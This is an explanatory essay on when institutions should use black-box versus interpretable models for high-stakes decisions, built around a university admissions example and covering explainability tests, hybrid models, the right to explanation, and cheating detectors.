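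Another approach is to build a neural network that works by comparison. Rudin describes one that identifies birds in photographs by comparing parts of the image, such as the head or throat, with parts of its training images. It adds up the weighted similarities to reach an answer, so the comparisons it displays are the ones it used. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from. An essay marker of this kind could show that Ana's last paragraph resembled passages from essays that readers had given a 4, much as examiners compare essays with sample scripts. But the network would also learn what counts as similar, so it might match two passages for their style while Ana assumed it had matched their arguments.

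Results on bird photographs are weak evidence about marking essays, and some researchers doubt that the approach generalises. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* argues that simple, self-explanatory methods cannot adequately model many real-world problems. Judging a whole essay may well be one of these problems. A university could measure the loss of accuracy by having two people mark several hundred essays, then comparing their marks with those from a language model and from a points table based on named features.

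### What counts as interpretable?

If only compact models count as interpretable, the accuracy gap is larger than the EBM figures suggest. The EBMs in the comparison of 24 datasets had 2,278 components on average, mostly entries in lookup tables, while the more compact rule-based models had roughly 94 to 140. The two rule-based models designed for that study trailed the leading models by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points of AUC on average.

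Rudin says there can be no single definition of interpretability. For structured data she favours models with few parts, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. *No silver bullet* argues that even the models people call interpretable need explaining. For example, the small surrogate tree described earlier requires an exam mark of 72 with prior credit and 84 without it. An applicant with a mark of 60 and no credit can trace her refusal through both of the tree's questions and conclude that her lack of credit counted against her, but the tree would have refused her with credit too.

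Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a test to replace the feeling that "we know it when we see it". To pass, a developer has to:

1. divide the model into parts and state in understandable terms what each part does
2. give evidence for each statement that the intended audience accepts, such as a calculation or an experiment
3. do the same for the way the parts combine, until the account covers the whole model

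Ana's formula passes easily. Each exam mark adds 0.05 to the score, the other two features work similarly, and the office compares the total with 6.0.

A regression with 10,000 features meets the first requirement just as easily, but probably fails the third. "Add up 10,000 numbers" is an accurate description, but readers learn almost nothing from it unless the features fall into meaningful groups. The same reasoning suggests that an EBM's 2,278 components need not disqualify it. People can take in a curve for exam marks at a glance, even though it may contain a hundred entries. An EBM with eight curves could therefore pass where one with 300 would not.

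Merry and colleagues think that dense neural networks, in which every node connects to every node in the next layer, fail their explainability test because nobody can find meaningful parts in them. Even a tiny network with 37 nodes has 336 connections and about 10¹⁰¹ ways to select some of them. Blind search is therefore hopeless, but a good explanation could still exist, so they treat passing the test as proof that a model is explainable but don't treat failing it as proof that it isn't.

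They apply the test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. It has 12 features and three interactions, which is a realistic size for an admissions model. Their account explains each feature, sorts the features into four groups, such as demographics and treatments, and combines the groups into one risk. However, they wrote the account for academics who know predictive models, so it does not show that a patient could follow it. The test also lets the audience decide what evidence is good enough, and a model can pass while being wrong about the world. A regulator that adopted the test would have to name the audience, which for admissions should include the applicant.

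### Sending some people to a black box

A hybrid model uses simple rules for some people and a black box for the rest. Developers can trade clarity for accuracy gradually by choosing how many people the rules cover. But the clear decisions may go mostly to one group.

Suppose Ana's university makes an offer to anyone with prior credit and an exam mark of at least 80, refuses anyone with a mark below 67, and uses a decision forest for everyone else. Of the 600 applicants from schools with college-level courses, 250 meet the rule for offers and 60 meet the rule for refusals, so the rules cover 52% of them. The 400 applicants from schools without such courses cannot have prior credit, so none of them can get an offer under the rules. The rules cover only the 40 with marks below 67, or 10%, who are all refused. The gap in coverage between the two groups is 42 percentage points. Ana is one of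 the applicants sent to the forest.

In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for four methods of building hybrid models, using data on reoffending, income and employment. They trained about 10,000 models with each method on each dataset and kept those with nearly the best accuracy. Gaps by age, sex or race appeared in almost every setting, and some came close to 100 points. They were usually largest when the rules covered between a quarter and three-quarters of people, the range in which a hybrid makes the most sense. With one method on the reoffending data, the rules generally covered African-American defendants less often than other defendants.

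The gap is in how often groups get a clear decision, favourable or not, so closing it does not make the outcomes fair. The researchers changed two of the methods to reject any set of rules with a gap of more than 5 points in the training data. This also substantially reduced the gaps for new cases, with little loss of accuracy and few extra rules. Differences between the groups' predictions often shrank too.

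The change did not help with a problem that affects individuals. Equally accurate hybrids often disagreed about whether a particular person should go to the rules or the black box, again mostly when both parts handled many people. The researchers scored this as

arbitrariness = 1 − 2 × |f − ½|

where f is the share of these models that use the rules for that person. If 90% of them do, the score is 0.2, and if half do, it is 1. Limiting the gap between groups left these scores much as they were. Ana could therefore get a three-line rule or an unexplained score from a forest, depending on which of several equally good models the university happened to train.

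## When should black-box systems be discouraged?

When an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box, Rudin's advice to use the interpretable model is hard to dispute. People disagree about cases where the black box makes fewer mistakes or where, as with essay marking, nobody has an interpretable model that can do the job. An institution then has to decide whether it owes people reasons even if it could decide more accurately without giving them. Philosophers have defended both answers, and the choice affects whether it makes sense to ban black boxes, only require that somebody check their output, or adopt a rule in between.

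### A right to reasons

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a complex proprietary model that rated teachers and helped the city decide whom to dismiss. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. One of their colleagues, Sarah Bax, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in this position have a right to an explanation.

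The argument starts from what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to protect her own interests when an institution has power over her. She needs to be able to influence the rules, plan around them, and hold decision makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. If Ana had known two years before applying that college credit counted, she could have looked for a way to earn some. To challenge her rejection, she needs to be able to find a clerk's error. If the university had explained why it wanted to reward college credit, her school could have objected before the rule took effect.

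On this account, an interest gives rise to a right only if it is weighty and under threat, no alternative protects it equally well, and protecting it is not too burdensome. Vredenburgh considers the interest weighty where people cannot reasonably avoid the institution, either because it can coerce them or because it distributes goods too important to forgo. University places are arguably such goods.

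Evidence of a problem with a decision cannot always replace the reasons for it. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, took personality tests, and was rejected every time. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family, and they could not learn from a bare score what the employer thought it measured or whether that was a good reason to reject someone.

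Under the due-process argument, people are owed an explanation whether or not it is useful. A court lets a defendant speak even if nothing she says is likely to change the verdict, because it owes her a hearing. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) reviews several arguments of this kind, including Seth Lazar's view that power over people is not legitimate merely because it produces good results. The judge in the Houston teachers' case reasoned similarly.

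Neither argument leads to a general ban on black-box systems. Vredenburgh's right does not apply when the stakes are low. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes a harm or distributes something people are entitled to, it may not use an opaque procedure that gives those people no chance to learn how to meet the rules. When it distributes a benefit people compete for, a rougher explanation is enough if all the competitors are about equally well informed. Vredenburgh would also let an institution decide with a complex model and explain the decision with simpler rules, if it gives people free access to experts who can help them.

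A general account of the rules can be enough for people to correct mistakes. The Australian government looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, so it sent mistaken debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct these mistakes without learning any more about their own cases. But that method was a simple division. Vredenburgh assumes that explanations of complex models are also possible and take little effort to produce, but the evidence on surrogates and attributions supports only the claim about effort.

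In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation, because it would be unnecessary, impossible to obtain or a poor way to get what they want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare to support a right. However, nobody has counted these cases, and an institution that doesn't explain its decisions is unlikely to discover many of them.

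Cordasco and Véliz, in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, object that explanations can make decisions worse. In open-ended decisions, where people have to discover what matters as they go, providing a reliable explanation that others can check reduces accuracy. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness and trust can justify detailed explanations in particular settings. Their objection applies better to reading personal statements, where an unexpected detail may be decisive, than to marking exams, where examiners set the criteria in advance.

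### Accuracy without explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should approach AI as it does the many treatments that doctors use without knowing how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, because experience showed that it relieved pain. As Buijsman summarises the argument, hospitals should not prefer an explainable system to a more accurate one in fields where people know little about the underlying causes. The less accurate system would miss diseases in some patients and send others for unnecessary tests.

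Durán and Jongsma defend a similar view, but in addition to good test results they require expert grounds for thinking that a system's outputs are a sound basis for the decision. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this requirement no matter how well it did on a test set.

In admissions, accuracy itself is hard to establish. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had the disease, but a university cannot check its refusals this way. A university also chooses what counts as a good student, so a model could predict first-year grades very well and still be the wrong tool for a university that wants to admit the people who will gain most from its teaching.

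Buijsman argues that even if only results matter, a system's accuracy can differ from the accuracy of the decisions people make with it. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with an AI system's help. Recruiters whose system was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose system was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. People can also lose the benefit of good advice by ignoring it. In a study of deceptive hotel reviews by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI was right 86% of the time. Participants who saw its answers were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a control group without AI. When participants disagreed with the AI, they usually kept their own answer.

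This does not show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman accepts that current methods mostly don't. He also accepts that if an opaque system leads to better final decisions, its results give no reason to reject it. He proposes that institutions avoid having an opaque system produce something close to the final decision for a person to check. They could still use it to support people who can explain their decision without mentioning it. For example, an admissions office could use a black box to flag transcripts that seem to be missing a page.

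London's view is also disputed within medicine. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge that preferring it is a "lethal prejudice". Blackman's review of the medical debate finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### The comparison with human decision makers

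A university that rejects a black box will usually rely on people instead, whose decisions can also be hard to understand. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) collects evidence that people often don't know why they decided as they did. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it, and prejudicial publicity affects judges much as it affects jurors. People also invent plausible reasons for their decisions afterwards.

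Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but want the same standard for people and machines. Like Górski, they model explanations on the reasons judges give, so they think it is a mistake to demand the inner workings of a neural network. In their view, an explanation need only state how the main factors counted, or what would have changed the outcome. They also think the amount of transparency people can expect should depend on the stakes.

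Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) applies this to recruitment. The law firm's hiring committee can say that a law student impressed the interviewers, but not how much weight her grades, school and body language each had. The firm suggests that a tool that scores CVs and lists its two most important factors would be no worse. The stricter treatment of machines also has a psychological explanation. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Emma Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

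Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should by default meet a higher standard than human decision-makers, because people design algorithms but not brains. Developers can inspect and change a design, which makes them more responsible for what it does. For example, the stability software on the Boeing 737 Max relied heavily on one sensor. When this sensor failed on Lion Air Flight 610, the software pushed the aircraft's nose down, and 189 people died. Somebody had to examine the design to find the fault, because saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing would not have revealed it. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that other considerations can override the higher standard.

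Hill adds in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is at least familiar. People go wrong in fairly stable and similar ways, while AI systems differ in their data and aims and change quickly. A university knows from long experience that admissions readers get tired and have favourites, so it can plan for that, but it may not know what to look for in a new model. Hill also thinks that human decision processes are safer, which is doubtful in admissions, since the program at St George's copied its prejudice from a human panel.

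Scale is another possible difference, since one model may assess every applicant while a human reader sees a few hundred. Zerilli and colleagues reply that supreme court judges also decide for a whole country, and that wider reach only raises the stakes for either kind of decision maker. That is right, but supreme courts publish long explanations of their decisions. The comparison with humans therefore better supports requiring more explanation from admissions officers than requiring less from software.

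### Interpretability as a means

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) doubts that opacity is the real problem. "Interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination. If so, they should ask for those things directly and consider every way of getting them. In a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pedeferri (2021) adds that even a complete account of what caused an output may not justify it.

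Much of the evidence on discrimination supports Krishnan's view. Neither Collier's test at St George's nor a comparison of admission rates between schools requires an explanation of the weights.

The argument is weaker when someone disputes a single decision. Buijsman points out that a person may accept all the facts in her file but object to the reasoning, which she can do only if she knows what it was. Krishnan also suggests that people can combine their own judgment with a model's output if they know which features it considered. The experiments Buijsman reviews make this unlikely, because people who saw how important each feature was made barely better decisions.

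Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability. The argument implies that an institution declining to use an interpretable model should be able to say how else it finds errors and discrimination, and show that those methods work.

### Gaming, trade secrets and lost accuracy

Institutions also have practical reasons to resist disclosure. *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data* examines several objections to full transparency, including gaming, loss of a company's competitive edge, and loss of privacy if data sets become public. Privacy is a good reason not to publish applicants' records, but a university can tell Ana why it turned her down without publishing them.

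Whether gaming is a serious objection to explaining a model depends on what the model measures. An applicant who learns that exam marks count most and studies harder has done what the university wanted. If she pads her essay because she learns that the software rewards length, the university is measuring the wrong thing. Vredenburgh therefore recommends telling people what tends to bring about the result the institution wants, so that they don't chase proxies for it. Secrecy also favours families who can pay a consultant to guess the formula. The objection is much stronger for software that detects cheating or fraud, because explaining even a good method would help people evade it.

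A supplier's trade secrets may be a reason to limit who sees the details, as in CK's case, but they are a poor reason to give the applicant no explanation, because the university chose the supplier. The ICO's *Explaining decisions made with AI* makes an organisation that buys a system mainly responsible for ensuring that the system can produce an explanation.

Lost accuracy is the most serious of these costs, since every additional mistake affects somebody. However, Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining deliberation*, disputes the common assumption that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability directly implies a conflict between the values behind them. The mistakes that remain at the end of the whole process matter more than those in the model's first output:

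errors left = errors made − errors found and corrected

Suppose an interpretable model is wrong about 120 of 1,000 university applicants and a black box is wrong about 90. If applicants and staff find 40 of the interpretable model's errors but only 5 of the black box's, the interpretable model leaves 80 errors and the black box 85, even though the black box was more accurate at first. If they find only 20 of the interpretable model's errors, it leaves 100, which is 15 more than the black box. These figures are invented, and no university seems to have published real ones, which is a reason to collect them before prioritizing either accuracy or explanation.

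### Forms of restriction

A ban is the simplest restriction. In 2018 a committee of the UK's House of Lords came close to recommending one, in a report quoted by Zerilli and colleagues. The committee considered it unacceptable to use any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. This might mean delaying such uses of neural networks until somebody found a way to explain them.

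Such a ban would be difficult to apply because its scope would depend on what counts as a full and satisfactory explanation. It could exclude an accurate model while allowing an unfair points table. It could also return decisions to people whose reasoning is no easier to understand. Ofqual's rule against using AI as the sole marker avoids some of these problems because it bans a use of AI rather than a type of model.

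Under a presumption against black boxes, an institution may use one for high-stakes decisions only if it first shows why it needs to. It might have to test an interpretable model on its own records and show that the black box is better by a margin set in advance, such as 20 more correct decisions per 1,000. Rudin's argument fits this approach well, and so does London's, since a system with a large and proven advantage would pass. The institution could still compare its preferred black box with an interpretable model that nobody tried hard to build, so a faculty committee or regulator should choose the test and see the results.

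The ICO's advice addresses similar questions but doesn't place the burden on either side. Organisations should first consider their field and the system's potential impact on people. They should then weigh the benefits and drawbacks of replacing their current system with one that may be harder to explain, and consider whether their data and the setting call for an interpretable model. If they choose a black box, they should check that the tools for explaining it suit the context and describe its behaviour accurately. These steps are sensible, but an organisation could follow them conscientiously and still choose the system it preferred at the start.

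Canada's Treasury Board places heavier duties on federal institutions when their automated systems have a higher impact. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which Etemad (2026) describes in *SCITUS*, requires institutions to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and sets four levels of impact. Etemad gives the sorting of visa applications as an example of Level III, or high impact, which requires peer review. Institutions had until 24 June 2026 to make systems they had developed or bought before 24 June 2025 comply with the directive's latest version.

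Scaling the requirements to the stakes avoids imposing the same paperwork on a practice quiz and a visa decision. But peer review has an expert examine the system, which does not by itself give the refused person any reasons. The requirements also depend on the assessment, and an institution that rates its own system has an incentive to rate it low. The directive binds federal institutions, so most universities would have to adopt something like it by choice.

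The most permissive approach is to allow black boxes if a human reviews the output. In May, Student Defense (2026), an American student advocacy organisation, published a guide with ten principles for AI in college admissions. The recommendations it highlights include human accountability for every admissions decision, telling people how the college uses AI before they apply, formal policies, continuous staff training, and limits on the data that suppliers receive. None of these restricts the type of model.

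Disclosure before the deadline is especially useful because applicants can still act on it. Accountability is a weaker requirement than it may seem, because a dean can be accountable for 20,000 decisions without having read a single file. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study were also responsible for their assessments, yet a better tool made them less careful. Human review is a real restriction only if the reviewer has the evidence, time and authority to reach a different result.

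### A five-question test

A university can draw five questions from these arguments to ask about any proposed use of a black box. The questions are an aid to judgment, and no court or regulator has adopted them as a test.

1. How severe would a wrong decision be, and could the university reverse it in time? Vredenburgh and Zerilli and colleagues agree that duties should grow with the stakes.
2. Does the university owe the person reasons? It does if the law requires them, and Vredenburgh's argument is strongest where the decision imposes a harm or withholds something the person has earned.
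3. Does an interpretable model do about as well on the university's own records? If so, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the black box.
4. Can anyone detect errors afterwards? Krishnan's alternatives to interpretability depend on this.
5. Can the person get an independent human decision? The reviewer should work from the original evidence, preferably before seeing the software's output.

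If a mistake would be minor and easy to reverse, the university can use a black box. Otherwise it should choose an interpretable model that does about as well. If no such model exists, it can use a black box in a supporting role, provided that people can detect its errors, somebody can give true reasons for the final decision, and an independent human decision is available. If any of these conditions is not met, the university should not use a black box.

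| Question | Admission refusal | Final exam mark | Practice feedback | Cheating flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | High; hard to reverse once places are full | High; reversible if re-marking is quick | Low; easy to reverse | High; an accusation does lasting harm |
| Reasons owed? | Yes, though how detailed is disputed | Yes | Not as a right | Yes, with the evidence |
| Interpretable model as good? | Often, for marks and other structured data | For fixed answers, but not for essays | Often not | For copied text, but not for AI-written text |
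| Errors detectable? | Only partly | Yes, by re-marking | Yes, by a teacher or the student | Often not |
| Independent human decision? | Yes, if someone reads the file | Yes, at a cost | A teacher can help | Yes, at a hearing with other evidence |
| Result | Discourage for refusals | Support for a human marker | Allow | At most a reason to look further |

Ana's university has structured data and could probably build an interpretable model that does nearly as well as a black box. It should not let a black box refuse applicants or set the order in which staff fill places. It could use one to choose refused applications for a second reading, since a mistake there is less likely to take away a place someone already had, but it should check which groups get those extra readings.

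London's supporters might accept a black box that predicts success much better, but they would need evidence about applicants the university has never taught. Zerilli and colleagues would probably accept one that states its main factors, if admissions staff explain no more than that about their own decisions. For Vredenburgh, a general account could suffice because a university place is a scarce benefit, provided applicants from every school received the account in time to act on it.

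**Final exam mark.** A student is entitled to the mark her work deserves, so Vredenburgh's distinction supports a stricter rule here than for admission. For questions with fixed answers, an answer key that people can read is enough. For essays, a human could give the mark and explain it using the marking criteria, with a black box as second marker. Another human would then read any essay on which the two markers disagree.

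The argument from accuracy is stronger here, because examiners can test the software on essays that several people have marked independently. If it agreed with their consensus more often than a single examiner does, London's view would favour letting it mark alone, as the Texas engine mostly does. Supporters of due process would still want a person to be able to defend the mark, and would object to a re-marking fee that some families cannot afford.

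**Practice feedback.** Suppose a language model comments on a student's draft essay and the mark doesn't count. A wrong comment wastes some time, but the student can ignore it or ask her teacher. This use would be acceptable under all the positions. Explanations are still valuable for learning. In an experiment by Spatola that Buijsman describes, people who got only answers from a chatbot relied on it more than those who also saw explanations, and kept relying on it when its answers got worse.

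The university should ask the questions again if it starts using the results for another purpose. For example, using practice scores to choose who enters an advanced course is a high-stakes decision, even though the software is the same.

Suppose a detector checks 1,000 essays, of which students wrote 950 honestly and used AI against the rules for 50. It flags 40 of the 50 and, by mistake, 19 of the 950. It is right about 971 essays, or 97%, but 19 of the 59 students it flags, almost a third, are innocent. High overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular flagged student cheated. An innocent student can rarely prove that she didn't cheat, and the university may never learn which flags were wrong.

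When software finds a copied passage, a teacher can compare the essay with the source, but a flag for AI-written text provides no source to compare. The flag should only prompt someone to look at drafts or talk to the student about her work, and a panel should not count it as evidence. Even this follow-up places an extra burden on second-language writers if the detector flags them more often, so the university should compare the rates.

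A defender of the detector could reply that teachers also suspect innocent students, and that software might wrongly flag fewer of them. Krishnan's approach would test that claim by comparing error rates. If the software had the lower error rate, it would be the better way to choose whom to question, but a disciplinary panel would still need evidence about this student. The university could reasonably keep the detector's method secret to stop people evading it, as long as it shows the accused student everything it intends to use against her.
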